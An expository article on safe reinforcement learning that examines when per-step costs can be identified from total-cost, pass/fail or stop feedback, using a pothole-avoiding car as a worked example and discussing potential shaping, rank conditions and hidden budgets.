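# Recovering per-step costs from total or pass/fail feedback: when it is possible, and what learned violation credits measure

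## Hidden costs, end-of-episode feedback and the meaning of identifiability

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot's control program, tries out actions and learns which ones bring a high total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. The standard method is to give each action a cost, separate from its reward, that measures how undesirable the action is, and to cap the total cost of an episode. In many applications nobody can write these costs down, but a supervisor who has watched a whole episode can often say how bad it was in total, or at least whether it was acceptable. Training an agent on such reports raises a credit assignment problem, because each report covers a whole episode while the agent chooses one action at a time.

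*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026), a paper on learning step-by-step safety signals from accept/reject labels, gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. Sensors can measure the time spent outside the lane. But the same swerve may be fine at low speed around an obstacle and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road or in bad weather, so a fixed cost per second with a fixed limit will misjudge one drive or the other. A passenger can still say afterwards whether the drive stayed within acceptable bounds. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes the same difficulty of specifying the cost in self-driving. The reward, travel time, is easy to define, but the cost would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes and account for every vehicle and pedestrian nearby.

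*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an electric car that must reach a charging station before it uses more energy than its battery holds. A meter measures the cost at each moment, and the limit is known. In the pothole example, both the cost at each moment and the limit are unknown.

### Trajectories, costs and budgets

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})$, and a prefix is its beginning up to some step. The per-step cost $C(s,a) \ge 0$ is a number that says how undesirable action $a$ is in state $s$. The budget $b$ is the largest total cost that is still acceptable; many papers call it the threshold. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts these together:

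$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward $R$ among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. With $\gamma = 1$ the sums are plain totals, as in the examples below. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write the safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the reward, which lets an algorithm subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and optimise the difference.

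The constraint limits expected cost, but a supervisor judges single drives. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a bound on expected cost does not guarantee that each trajectory stays within it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent may repeat an action that earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or move on. If the limit on expected damage is $c$, the best policy repeats the action with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For a limit of 5 that probability is 5/6, and the chance of six or more repetitions is $(5/6)^6$, so about a third of episodes exceed the limit even though the policy satisfies the constraint. Wachi and colleagues also list a stricter form, in which the total must stay within the budget with probability 1.

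### What the supervisor can report

In a six-step drive, the car keeps to its lane for two steps, crosses into the oncoming lane, passes the pothole, returns, and drives on. Suppose the hidden costs are 0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0 and the budget is 5. The running total is then 0, 0, 3, 5, 6, 6, so the car first exceeds the budget at step 5.

| Feedback | What the supervisor gives | For this drive |
|---|---|---|
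| Total cost | One number, the sum of the per-step costs, possibly with noise | 6 |
| Budget label | One bit: accepted if the total is within the budget | Rejected |
| Checkpoint labels | A pass/fail label for the prefix at each of several intermediate steps; here budget labels after steps 2, 4 and 6 | Accepted, accepted, rejected |
| Any-unsafe label, whole drive | One bit: rejected if at least one step was unsafe | Rejected |
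| Any-unsafe label, two-step segments | The same bit for each segment | Accepted, rejected, rejected |
| Stop signal | The moment at which the supervisor halts the agent | For instance, a stop at step 2; steps 3 to 6 never happen |

The budget label and the any-unsafe label are easy to confuse because each is a single bit for the whole drive, and here both are "rejected". With a budget of 7, the supervisor would accept the drive under the budget rule but still reject it under the any-unsafe rule, which allows no step with a positive cost. Chirra and colleagues use the any-unsafe rule because, they argue, human evaluators apply it more consistently than a rule based on the number of unsafe states or on their own overall judgement. They also prefer binary answers to numerical ones, because people find them more intuitive and give them more consistently. Exact total costs are therefore more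 likely to come from an automatic monitor than from a passenger.

Checkpoints narrow down when the total cost exceeded the budget. Since costs are never negative, the total stays over budget once it has gone over, so an acceptance after step 4 and a rejection after step 6 mean that it went over at step 5 or 6. The most dangerous step can come earlier. In the drive it is step 3, which lies inside a prefix that the supervisor accepted, while step 5, where the total passes the budget, has the smallest positive cost. Low and colleagues use checkpoints every 20 steps in eight of their twelve main tasks, whose episodes run to 500 or 1,000 steps.

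A stop signal has a complication of its own: people stop an agent because of what they expect it to do next. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability of a stop in state $s$ as

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}C(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\pi\Big]\Big),$$

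where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how cautious the supervisor is. For the drive above, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, this gives a 28% chance of a stop at step 1, before anything has gone wrong. The chance is 41% at step 3 if the car gets that far, and only about 10% at step 5, where it actually breaks the budget. The time of a stop thus mixes the costs with the supervisor's forecast of the car's behaviour. Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to say when they would halt an agent in recorded episodes, and the model came close to the typical human stopping time in three of the four episodes they plot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends emergency stops only as a supplement to other feedback, because they are infrequent and carry little information.

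### Identifiability and equivalent costs

Suppose the supervisor reports on every trajectory the car could drive, any number of times. If only one cost function fits all of those reports, the cost is identifiable from that kind of feedback. If several fit, more reports of the same kind won't help determine which is correct.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns everything that unlimited data from the source would show. Their definition also applies to costs, since a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Two cost functions $C_1$ and $C_2$ are equivalent when $f(C_1) = f(C_2)$, and the cost is identifiable when no other cost function is equivalent to the true one. Identifiability always depends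 on assumptions, such as whether cost depends only on the current state and action, or whether the learner knows the budget. Chirra and colleagues assume a known budget and per-step costs of either 0 or 1, which rules out many candidates before the learner sees any labels.

The pothole drive shows how different costs can be equivalent. If we add 1 to the cost of every crossing out of the lane and subtract 1 from the cost of every return, the drive costs 0, 0, 4, 2, 0, 0, and the total is still 6. Any other drive that starts and ends in the car's own lane also keeps its total, because it has as many returns as crossings. As long as every return originally cost at least 1, both versions are valid costs, and the learner cannot distinguish them even from exact totals for all such drives. With budget labels, doubling every cost and the hidden budget leaves every drive's label unchanged. Low and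 colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a baseline they built, which estimates costs and budget together. If the estimated budget and each trajectory's estimated total rise by the same constant, the predictions do not change. They suggest that this may explain the baseline's erratic results.

Having too little data is a different problem. From the single reported total of 6, a learner could conclude that each of the six steps cost 1. One more drive, in which the car stays in its lane throughout and the total is 0, refutes that. The learner lacked coverage, meaning labelled trajectories that include the relevant states and actions, and more driving supplies it.

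A learning algorithm can also waste information that the feedback contains. Chirra and colleagues train their cost model by giving each step the label of the segment it came from. The best-fitting score for a step is then the share of its appearances that fall in accepted segments, and the model counts the step as unsafe if the score is below one half. If a harmless piece of driving occurs in four segments, and the supervisor rejected three of them because of something else, its score is 1/4 and the model flags it as unsafe. Yet if the labels contain no errors, the one accepted segment proves it harmless. Chirra and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer with more data or shorter segments, but they can guarantee that none occur only when each segment is a single step. With enough labels, the learned cost never understates the true one, so the mistakes err towards caution.

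The kind of feedback that is most informative with unlimited data may not be the most informative with a small amount. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of feedback narrows the set of possible reward functions in a small environment. Demonstrations of good behaviour narrowed it most with five queries of each kind, but comparisons between pairs of trajectories narrowed it most with unlimited queries. Emergency stops narrowed it least in both cases. Larian and colleagues also show that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave ambiguity, some of which they call "structural rather than data-driven". More labels from the same environment do not remove this structural ambiguity, but feedback from an environment with different dynamics may.

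Everything so far assumes that the learner has the right model of how the supervisor gives feedback. Skalse and colleagues also treat errors in this model as a separate problem, because real people rarely fit the model exactly, and a learner with the wrong model can reach wrong conclusions even with unlimited data.

### Predicting labels, training a policy, knowing the costs

Ambiguity does not always matter, and Skalse and colleagues give a test for when it does. Let $g(C)$ be whatever one wants to work out from the cost function $C$. The feedback is sufficient for that purpose if any two cost functions that produce the same feedback also give the same answer, so that $f(C_1) = f(C_2)$ implies $g(C_1) = g(C_2)$. The same feedback can therefore be sufficient for some purposes but not others.

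The least demanding purpose is to predict the label of a whole trajectory. The supervisor reports $g$ directly, so unlimited labels determine it, whatever the per-step costs are. A model can still do well with finite data. Before policy training began, Low and colleagues' model correctly predicted between 89% and 97% of held-out trajectory labels, depending on the task. They warn against treating this accuracy as the main indicator of safety. They keep retraining the model during policy learning because the changing policy produces trajectories unlike those in the model's initial training data.

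Training a policy that the supervisor will accept requires more. Low and colleagues write the requirement as $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\Psi(\tau)] \ge d$, where $\Psi(\tau)$ is 1 for an accepted trajectory and 0 for a rejected one. They usually set $d$ to 0.9, so at least nine drives in ten should pass. To work towards this, an optimiser needs a signal at every step, and it can use a surrogate cost, a learned per-step number that replaces the true cost. The surrogate must steer the policy correctly, including in situations that the policy reaches only because of the training, but it need not match the true cost at each step. For example, suppose a car is trained on the costs 0, 0, 4, 2, 0, 0 instead of 0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the costs of every other crossing and return are changed in the same way. Every drive that starts and ends in the car's lane still has the same total, so the constraint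 is the same.

Both of these cost functions predict every label correctly and lead the optimiser to the same policies, but one assigns a small cost to the return to the lane and the other assigns none. Success at prediction and training therefore does not establish that a learner has found the true per-step costs. Establishing that requires a separate argument based on the kind of feedback and the assumptions behind it. Low and colleagues do not claim to have such an argument. Their method produces violation credits, the factors by which each further step changes the predicted probability that no violation has yet occurred. They describe these credits as "control-relevant safety surrogates rather than identifiable recovery of hidden ground-truth costs".

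## What the total cost of a trajectory reveals about each step

An exact total gives more information than a pass/fail label for the same whole trajectory, since the total cannot be recovered from the label. Anyone who knows the total and the budget can work out the budget label, and because costs are never negative, a total above zero means that at least one step was unsafe. Any ambiguity that remains with exact totals therefore also remains with whole-trajectory labels.

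### One equation per trajectory

Suppose an environment has only three kinds of step, named a, b and c, where a kind of step means one particular action in one particular state. Their hidden costs are $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$. One trajectory consists of a and b and costs 3 in total. Another consists of a, b and c and costs 5. Each total is a linear equation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_a\\x_b\\x_c\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\5\end{pmatrix}.$$

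The matrix on the left, $N$, has one row per trajectory and one column per kind of step, and its entries count how often each kind occurs. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $x_c = 2$. The two totals don't determine the other two costs, because $x_a = 1$ and $x_b = 2$ fit both totals, and so do $x_a = 3$ and $x_b = 0$. Suppose we add a third trajectory, a, a, b, with a total of 4. It contains one more a than the first trajectory and costs 1 more, so $x_a = 1$ and $x_b = 2$.

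In general, two cost vectors produce the same totals when their difference $z$ satisfies $Nz = 0$. If the costs can be any numbers, they are identifiable exactly when no $z$ other than zero does this, which is what it means for $N$ to have full column rank. There must be at least as many trajectories as kinds of step, but a large number of trajectories isn't enough. The trajectory b, a, c has the same counts as a, b, c, and a, b, a, b merely doubles the first row, so neither would have helped above. (With a discount factor below 1, each entry is a sum of weights $\gamma^t$ instead of a plain count, and the order of the steps does carry information.)

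Costs that cannot be negative are sometimes identifiable without full column rank. If the trajectory a, b had a total cost of 0, both steps would have to cost 0. If each cost must be 0 or 1, as Chirra and colleagues assume, a total of 2 would also mean that each step cost 1, but a total of 1 would not show which step was unsafe. However, if the true costs are all positive and otherwise unrestricted, full column rank is still necessary, because adding a small enough multiple of $z$ to them would not make any of them negative.

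Even when the feedback does not identify individual costs, it may determine the total cost of a new trajectory. The first two trajectories determine the cost of a, b, c, c, because its counts are twice the second row minus the first, which gives $2\times 5-3=7$. The cost of a, a, b is still undetermined, since it is $3+x_a$ and could be anything from 3 to 6. A learner can work with such a range instead of choosing one answer. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) searches all the reward functions that fit the feedback for those that give a chosen objective its largest and smallest values, and then averages them. Averaging can be unsafe, because with a budget of 5, a learner that used the midpoint of 4.5 would accept a trajectory that might cost 6.

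Noise in the totals changes little if it averages out. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026), each trajectory comes with one number whose mean is the sum of the hidden per-step rewards. The learner fits a per-step model by minimising the squared difference between the reported numbers and the modelled sums. With unlimited reports, the noise disappears, leaving the same equations and rank condition. But if a supervisor consistently exaggerates the cost of long drives, the learner solves the wrong equations. Ren and Xie's guarantees concern the quality of the learned policy and do not require a unique solution for each step.

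The rank condition also appears in work on other kinds of feedback. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers people who compare trajectories but see only part of what happened. Their choices determine the reward function up to a constant exactly when the linear map from rewards to what they judge sends only the zero reward function to zero. The paper adds that identifying the totals is enough to optimise a policy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) infers one player's reward from that player's responses to another. It finds that exact recovery fails when there are fewer equations than unknowns, and instead seeks a reward that approximately preserves the players' behaviour.

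### Ambiguities that remain with every total known

In the example, a well-chosen third trajectory was enough. But some gaps in rank come from the structure of the environment or the cost function, and these remain even if the supervisor reports the total cost of every possible trajectory.

The simplest case is when costs may depend on the step number and all episodes have the same length $H$. Every trajectory then contains each step number exactly once, so adding a constant $k_t$ to every cost at step $t$ changes every total by $k_1+\dots+k_H$. If the constants sum to zero, all totals stay the same. With three steps, for example, adding 2 to all costs at the first step and subtracting 1 from all costs at the second and third changes no total. $H-1$ of the constants can therefore be chosen freely, however many trajectories the supervisor has scored. Safety costs avoid this ambiguity if a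 harmless option with cost 0 exists at every step. A negative $k_t$ would give that option a negative cost, so no constant can be negative, and since they sum to zero, all must be zero.

Potential shaping generalises this. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the costs to

$$C'(s,a,s') = C(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. With $\gamma = 1$, the additions along a trajectory telescope: each $\Phi(s_t)$ enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and only $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. If the potential has the same value at every permitted start and end, the totals do not change.

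The altered costs of the pothole drive in the previous section come from giving the car's own lane a potential of 0 and the oncoming lane a potential of 1. A potential of −3 in the oncoming lane would instead change the original costs of 0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0 to 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 0. If every crossing costs 3 and every return costs 1, the oncoming lane can have any potential from −3, which makes the crossing cost 0, to 1, which makes the return cost 0. The totals therefore determine that a crossing and a return together cost 4, but not how that cost is divided between them.

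A more detailed description of the state makes this worse. Suppose the state also records whether the car has passed the pothole, and the car has no other way into or out of the oncoming lane. The positions before and after the pothole can then have different potentials, so any division of the 6 units among crossing, passing and returning fits the totals.

A trajectory with a total cost of 0 limits which potentials are possible. Every cost function that fits must assign 0 to each of its steps, so every state it passes through has the same potential as the start. Uneventful drives thus fix the potential for ordinary driving. The remaining ambiguity is about states that the car cannot enter and leave without incurring a cost, such as the oncoming lane. The division of cost among steps matters most there to someone investigating what went wrong.

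### Random transitions and averages

The shaped cost above depends on the next state. If the learner knows that cost depends only on the current state and action, random transitions can rule out many potentials. Suppose a car steers close to the centre line at a cost of 3. Half the time it stays in its lane and the drive ends. Otherwise it drifts across and has to return, which costs 1. The supervisor sees drives with totals of 3 and 4, and can work out the cost of the return from the difference. If the same steering always led across the line, the supervisor would see only the total of 4 and couldn't tell how to divide it between the two steps.

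The steering step's cost would depend on where the car ended up, unless both outcomes had the same potential. A cost function of state and action alone cannot express that dependence. Skalse and colleagues point out that this restriction usually still allows some shaping, and that in a deterministic environment it allows all of it, because the action already determines the next state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) has a related result for learning from an expert's behaviour. A reward that depends only on the state is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the transitions connect all states in a sense the paper calls "linked".

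The potentials return if the supervisor reports only an average over many drives, as a fleet operator might who knows the mean damage under each driving policy. In the steering example the average is $3+\tfrac12\cdot 1=3.5$. A steering cost of 3.5 with a free return gives the same average, and so does a steering cost of 2.5 with a return that costs 2. The general form of the change is

$$C'(s,a)=C(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]-\Phi(s),$$

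which depends only on state and action, even when transitions are random. The CMDP constraint also uses expected cost, so all these versions impose the same constraint as long as the environment stays the same. If the car began to drift across 90% of the time, however, the true average would rise to 3.9, while the version with the free return would still predict 3.5.

The same ambiguity limits learning from demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers experts who usually, but not always, choose the better action. For fixed-length episodes and rewards that may depend on the step number, it proves that the experts' behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential minus its expected next value, and up to arbitrary changes where the experts never go. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result for stationary rewards to Magnac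 and Thesmar's (2002) work on dynamic discrete choice, the branch of economics that infers people's preferences from sequences of decisions.

### Credits that depend on the whole history

So far the cost of a step could depend on the state, the action and perhaps the step number. Many learned models instead read the whole prefix before they score a step, and they have far more freedom. Let $h$ be any function that assigns a number to each prefix, with 0 for the empty prefix and the true total for each complete trajectory. The credits

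$$c_t = h(\text{prefix up to } t) - h(\text{prefix up to } t-1)$$

add up to the total for every trajectory, whatever values $h$ takes in between. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this construction to show that any reward for a complete sequence can be written as a sum of such terms. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on learning from delayed rewards, likewise notes that ways of redistributing a total over a sequence "can be very general".

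In the count matrix, each prefix now has its own column. Each complete trajectory of two or more steps adds an equation and an unknown that appears in no other equation, the credit for its last step. There are always more unknowns than equations. Requiring credits to be non-negative still rules out some splits, because the credits over a prefix can't sum to more than the smallest total among the trajectories that continue from it. If two steps of ordinary lane-keeping could have led to a harmless drive, with a total of 0, both steps must have credits of 0. Once the car has crossed, if the smallest possible total is 4, the credits so far can sum to anything from 0 to 4.

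Return decomposition methods spread a known total over the steps. They often avoid this freedom by fitting a model that depends only on the current state and action, as *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) does. Whether this is justified depends on the true cost. For example, if each second in the oncoming lane is more serious than the last, the state must record how long the car has been there, or no cost function of this form will fit.

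### The theorems on returns and comparisons

Potential shaping entered reinforcement learning for a different purpose. Designers often add rewards to guide an agent during training, and they want to know which additions are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding differences of a potential never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other addition may change them, unless it only multiplies all rewards by a positive number.

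Skalse and colleagues use the same transformation to describe what data leave undetermined. They assume finitely many states and actions, endless episodes, a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, and rewards that may depend on the next state. An episode that ends is a special case in which the agent enters a terminal state, where the potential must be 0, and receives no further reward. They prove that the returns of all possible trajectories from the permitted start states determine the reward function up to exactly two kinds of change: potential shaping with a potential of 0 at every start state, and arbitrary changes to transitions that no episode can reach.

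One direction of the proof is the telescoping sum above, in which the discount makes the last term vanish. For the other direction, suppose two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ give every trajectory the same return, $G=G'$. Take any reachable state $s$, a prefix $\zeta$ of $n$ steps that leads to it, and a continuation $\xi$ from it. Since the returns of the joined trajectory agree,

$$G(\xi)-G'(\xi)=\frac{G'(\zeta)-G(\zeta)}{\gamma^{n}}.$$

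The right-hand side does not involve the continuation, so the difference on the left must have the same value, $\Phi(s)$, for every continuation from $s$. Comparing the continuations before and after a single transition then gives $R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. The two reward functions can therefore differ on reachable transitions only by potential shaping.

The other theorems cover fragments, which may start in any state and have any length, and comparisons, in which a supervisor says which of two trajectories is better.

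| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact totals, whole trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 at every start state; unreachable transitions |
| Exact totals, fragments | Only transitions that can never occur |
| Noisy comparisons, whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every start state; unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons, fragments | Only transitions that can never occur |
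| Noise-free comparisons, whole trajectories | At least the shaping allowed under noisy comparisons, the scale of the rewards, and unreachable transitions; in some environments more |
| Noise-free comparisons, fragments | At least the scale and transitions that can never occur; in some environments any change that preserves the order of single-transition rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Noise-free comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every start state; the scale; unreachable transitions |

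Noisy comparisons determine more than noise-free ones. In the noise model, the supervisor prefers the second trajectory with probability $e^{\beta G_2}/(e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2})$, where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two returns and $\beta$ measures the supervisor's reliability. With $\beta=1$, the supervisor chooses correctly 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. The error rate therefore reveals how much the returns differ, while the choices of a supervisor who never errs reveal only which return is higher. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

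The difference between totals and comparisons matters more for a safety budget than for an ordinary reward. A potential of −3 at the start and 0 at the end adds 3 to the cost of every trajectory, which leaves all comparisons and the ranking of policies unchanged. But suppose the budget is 5 and two drives have total costs of 3 and 6. Only the first is within budget, and after the shift neither is. A learner can't work out where a fixed numerical budget falls from comparisons alone, but it can from exact totals, because they allow only potentials that are 0 at the start.

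### When totals do determine the costs

The table suggests scoring fragments as well as whole episodes. If the supervisor reports the total for a drive and the total for the same drive stopped one step earlier, the difference is the cost of the last step. In the pothole example, stopping the car in the oncoming lane right after the crossing would give a total of 3, which would settle how the cost is split between the crossing and the return.

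Whole episodes of fixed length $H$ can also be enough. Suppose that cost depends only on the state and action, every action can lead to any state, the start state can occur again later, and the supervisor scores every possible trajectory. By the argument in the proof above, two cost functions with the same totals can differ only by changes in a potential, which here may also depend on the step number. Since every action can lead to any state, the potential cannot depend on the state, so the two cost functions differ by a constant at each step number. The costs do not depend on the step number, so this constant is the same $k$ at every step after the first. At the first step it must be $-(H-1)k$ to keep the total unchanged. The start state occurs both at the first step and later, so $k=-(H-1)k$. Therefore $k=0$, and the two cost functions are the same.

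These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a real car doesn't meet them because it can't reach every position in one step. They still show which properties help with recovery: costs that don't change with the step number, partly random transitions, and trajectories that mix the same states in different ways.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, claim a more general positive result. They model the state and action as collections of variables, some of which influence the hidden reward at each step, and they observe the states, the actions and the total. Their theorem says that the per-step reward function is identifiable, together with the causal links between the variables and the rules by which the state changes. It assumes the following:

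- The reward depends on the current state and action through a function that stays the same over time, and the total is the (possibly discounted) sum of the rewards.
- No unobserved variable influences two or more of the variables in the model, and no variable influences another within the same time step.
- The variables are independent of one another wherever the causal graph implies it (the global Markov condition) and nowhere else (faithfulness).
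- Chance enters as noise that is added to each reward and each state variable, independently and with the same distribution every time.

In their proof, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, $r_t=W^\top\phi(s_t,a_t)+\epsilon_t$. The total is then $W^\top\sum_t\phi(s_t,a_t)$ plus noise, so summed features replace the visit counts in the count matrix. To find $W$, they minimise the squared error on the totals plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ on large weights. Because this problem has exactly one solution, they conclude that the data identify $W$.

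That conclusion does not follow, because the penalty produces a unique solution whether or not the data determine the weights. In the example with a, b and c, suppose the learner sees only the first two trajectories. As it sees them more often, the penalised solution approaches the smallest weights that fit, which are $x_a=x_b=1.5$ and $x_c=2$. These weights match both totals perfectly, but two of the three are wrong. The theorem also needs the summed features to vary enough across trajectories to have full column rank, a condition the proof does not state. The Markov and faithfulness conditions do not guarantee this, since they concern which variables depend on each other, not how large the effects are. Noise in the state transitions, which the model allows, helps because it rules out many potentials.

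The experiments of Zhang and colleagues fit the theorem's assumptions well. They use simulated robots whose rewards follow a fixed formula, and the learner sees only the episode total. In plots for a four-legged robot, the learned per-step rewards follow the true ones closely. The learned causal links are less stable. In a swimming task, after a million steps, the model linked 78% of the state variables to the reward when such links were not penalized, and 17% under the strongest penalty tried. The difference may reflect limited training rather than a lack of identifiability, but it shows that the structure a learner finds can depend on a setting that does not come from the data.

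### Do the assumptions suit safety costs?

Simulated safety benchmarks largely use a fixed rule to compute cost. For example, when Low and colleagues test whether policies keep a benchmark's total cost to 25 or less, the simulator computes that cost by the same rule throughout. A passenger who judges real drives is a harder case.

A passenger may become stricter after a near miss, which violates the assumption of a fixed cost function. Zhang and colleagues list changing rewards among the limitations of their method, along with confounders and partially observed states, both of which are likely on the road. Suppose a human driver brakes hard whenever a child stands near the kerb, and the sensors do not record the child. The passenger gives those drives a high cost because of the danger to the child. A regression on the recorded data will attribute this cost to the braking, and a policy trained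 on the result may learn to brake less.

Faithfulness can fail because of good engineering. If a car slows down in fog by just enough to keep the danger constant, fog and cost can appear unrelated in the data even though fog makes driving at any given speed more dangerous. The noise assumption is also awkward when costs cannot be negative. If the true cost of a step is 0, noise that averages to zero must be absent from that step, and if noise has the same distribution at every step, it must be absent from all of them. We can fix this by attributing the noise to the passenger's report of the total, since the equations contain only the sum of the noise.

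Additivity is more basic, because the linear system assumes it. It fails if a passenger judges a drive by its worst moment, or tolerates two small lapses but not three. It also fails under the any-unsafe rule of Chirra and colleagues, in which the probability that a segment passes is the product of its steps' probabilities of being safe, not a sum of costs.

Careful driving does not vary enough to satisfy the rank condition. If test drivers always cross, pass and return in the same way, the counts for all three manoeuvres are the same, and the totals determine only the sum of the three costs. Separating the costs requires drives in which the car lingers in the oncoming lane or turns back early, which may be possible to collect only through more dangerous driving or in a simulator.

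## What a pass/fail label under a hidden budget reveals

A budget label tells the learner only on which side of the budget a trajectory's total lies. In the previous section, each exact total gave an equation for the hidden costs. A label gives an inequality instead, and the budget $b$ becomes one more unknown. If a trajectory contains $n_i$ steps of kind $i$, and each of them costs $c_i$, then

$$\text{accepted: } \sum_i n_i c_i\le b,\qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } \sum_i n_i c_i> b .$$

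Any non-negative costs and budget that satisfy all of these inequalities fit the labels perfectly. Until we add noise below, we assume that the supervisor makes no mistakes.

### Two changes that no label can detect

As the first section noted, doubling every cost and the budget changes no label. The same is true for any positive factor $m$, because $m\sum_i n_i c_i\le mb$ exactly when $\sum_i n_i c_i\le b$. The labels therefore don't determine the scale of the costs, but a learner can fix it by setting the budget to 1 and expressing each cost as a share of the budget.

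If all episodes have the same length $T$, we can also add a constant $k$ to the cost of every step and $kT$ to the budget:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(C_t+k)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t+kT\ \le\ b+kT\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t\le b .$$

With $k=1$, the pothole drive costs 1, 1, 4, 3, 2, 1 instead of 0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0. Its total rises from 6 to 12 and the budget from 5 to 11, so it is still over by 1. Exact totals would reveal this change, but pass/fail labels cannot. In the altered version, even ordinary lane-keeping has a cost. This ambiguity disappears if the learner knows in advance that some kind of step costs nothing. Constants that depend on the step number also no longer have to sum to zero, because the hidden budget can shift by their sum.

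Low and colleagues suspect that an ambiguity causes their baseline's erratic results, and this shift is one form of it. In the baseline, a small neural network estimates the cost of each step, and a separate learned number estimates the budget. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, then turns the remaining budget into a probability of acceptance.

The shift alone would not produce bad policies, because a limit on the plain total would shift by the same amount. But the constraint that Low and colleagues write for the baseline discounts later costs, while the sigmoid uses the plain total. With their discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, adding $k$ to every step raises the budget by $1000k$ but the discounted total by only about $100k$. If the implementation follows the formula, the constraint becomes much too loose. Low and colleagues mention another possible cause,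 that a network scoring each step on its own cannot represent dependence on earlier steps.

### Slack between possible totals

Pass/fail labels leave more than scale and shift undetermined. Suppose there are two kinds of step, x with a true cost of 1 and y with a true cost of 2, and the budget is 3. The supervisor labels every possible trajectory. Five of these labels imply all the others, because a rejected trajectory stays over budget when steps are added, and an accepted one stays within budget when steps are removed.

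| Trajectory | True total | Label | What the label requires | With $c_x=1$ and $b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, x, x | 3 | Accepted | $3c_x\le b$ | Already true |
| x, y | 3 | Accepted | $c_x+c_y\le b$ | $c_y\le 2$ |
| x, x, x, x | 4 | Rejected | $4c_x>b$ | Already true |
| x, x, y | 4 | Rejected | $2c_x+c_y>b$ | $c_y>1$ |
| y, y | 4 | Rejected | $2c_y>b$ | $c_y>1.5$ |

Even a learner who knew the budget and the cost of x could determine only that $1.5<c_y\le 2$, because each trajectory keeps the same label for every value in that range. For example, a cost of 1.6 changes the total of x, y from 3 to 2.6, which is still within the budget, and the total of y, y from 4 to 3.2, which is still over it.

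If the learner does not know the cost of x either, we can still set $b=3$ to remove the scale ambiguity. The inequalities then reduce to

$$0.75<c_x\le 1,\qquad 1.5<c_y\le 3-c_x .$$

On a graph with $c_x$ on one axis and $c_y$ on the other, the costs that fit the labels fill a four-sided region, with the true costs (1, 2) at one corner. Even with unlimited labels, we can conclude only that the ratio $c_y/c_x$ is more than 1.5 and less than 3, although y is in fact exactly twice as bad as x.

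Economists face the same problem when they explain a yes/no decision by a weighted sum of characteristics. Komarova (2009), in *Binary Choice Models with Discrete Regressors*, studies cases in which the characteristics, like step counts, take only discrete values, such as years of education or number of children. She shows that the weights that fit form a convex polyhedron, a region bounded by finitely many linear inequalities. The region includes some of its faces but not others, which matches the mixture of $\le$ and $>$ in the table.

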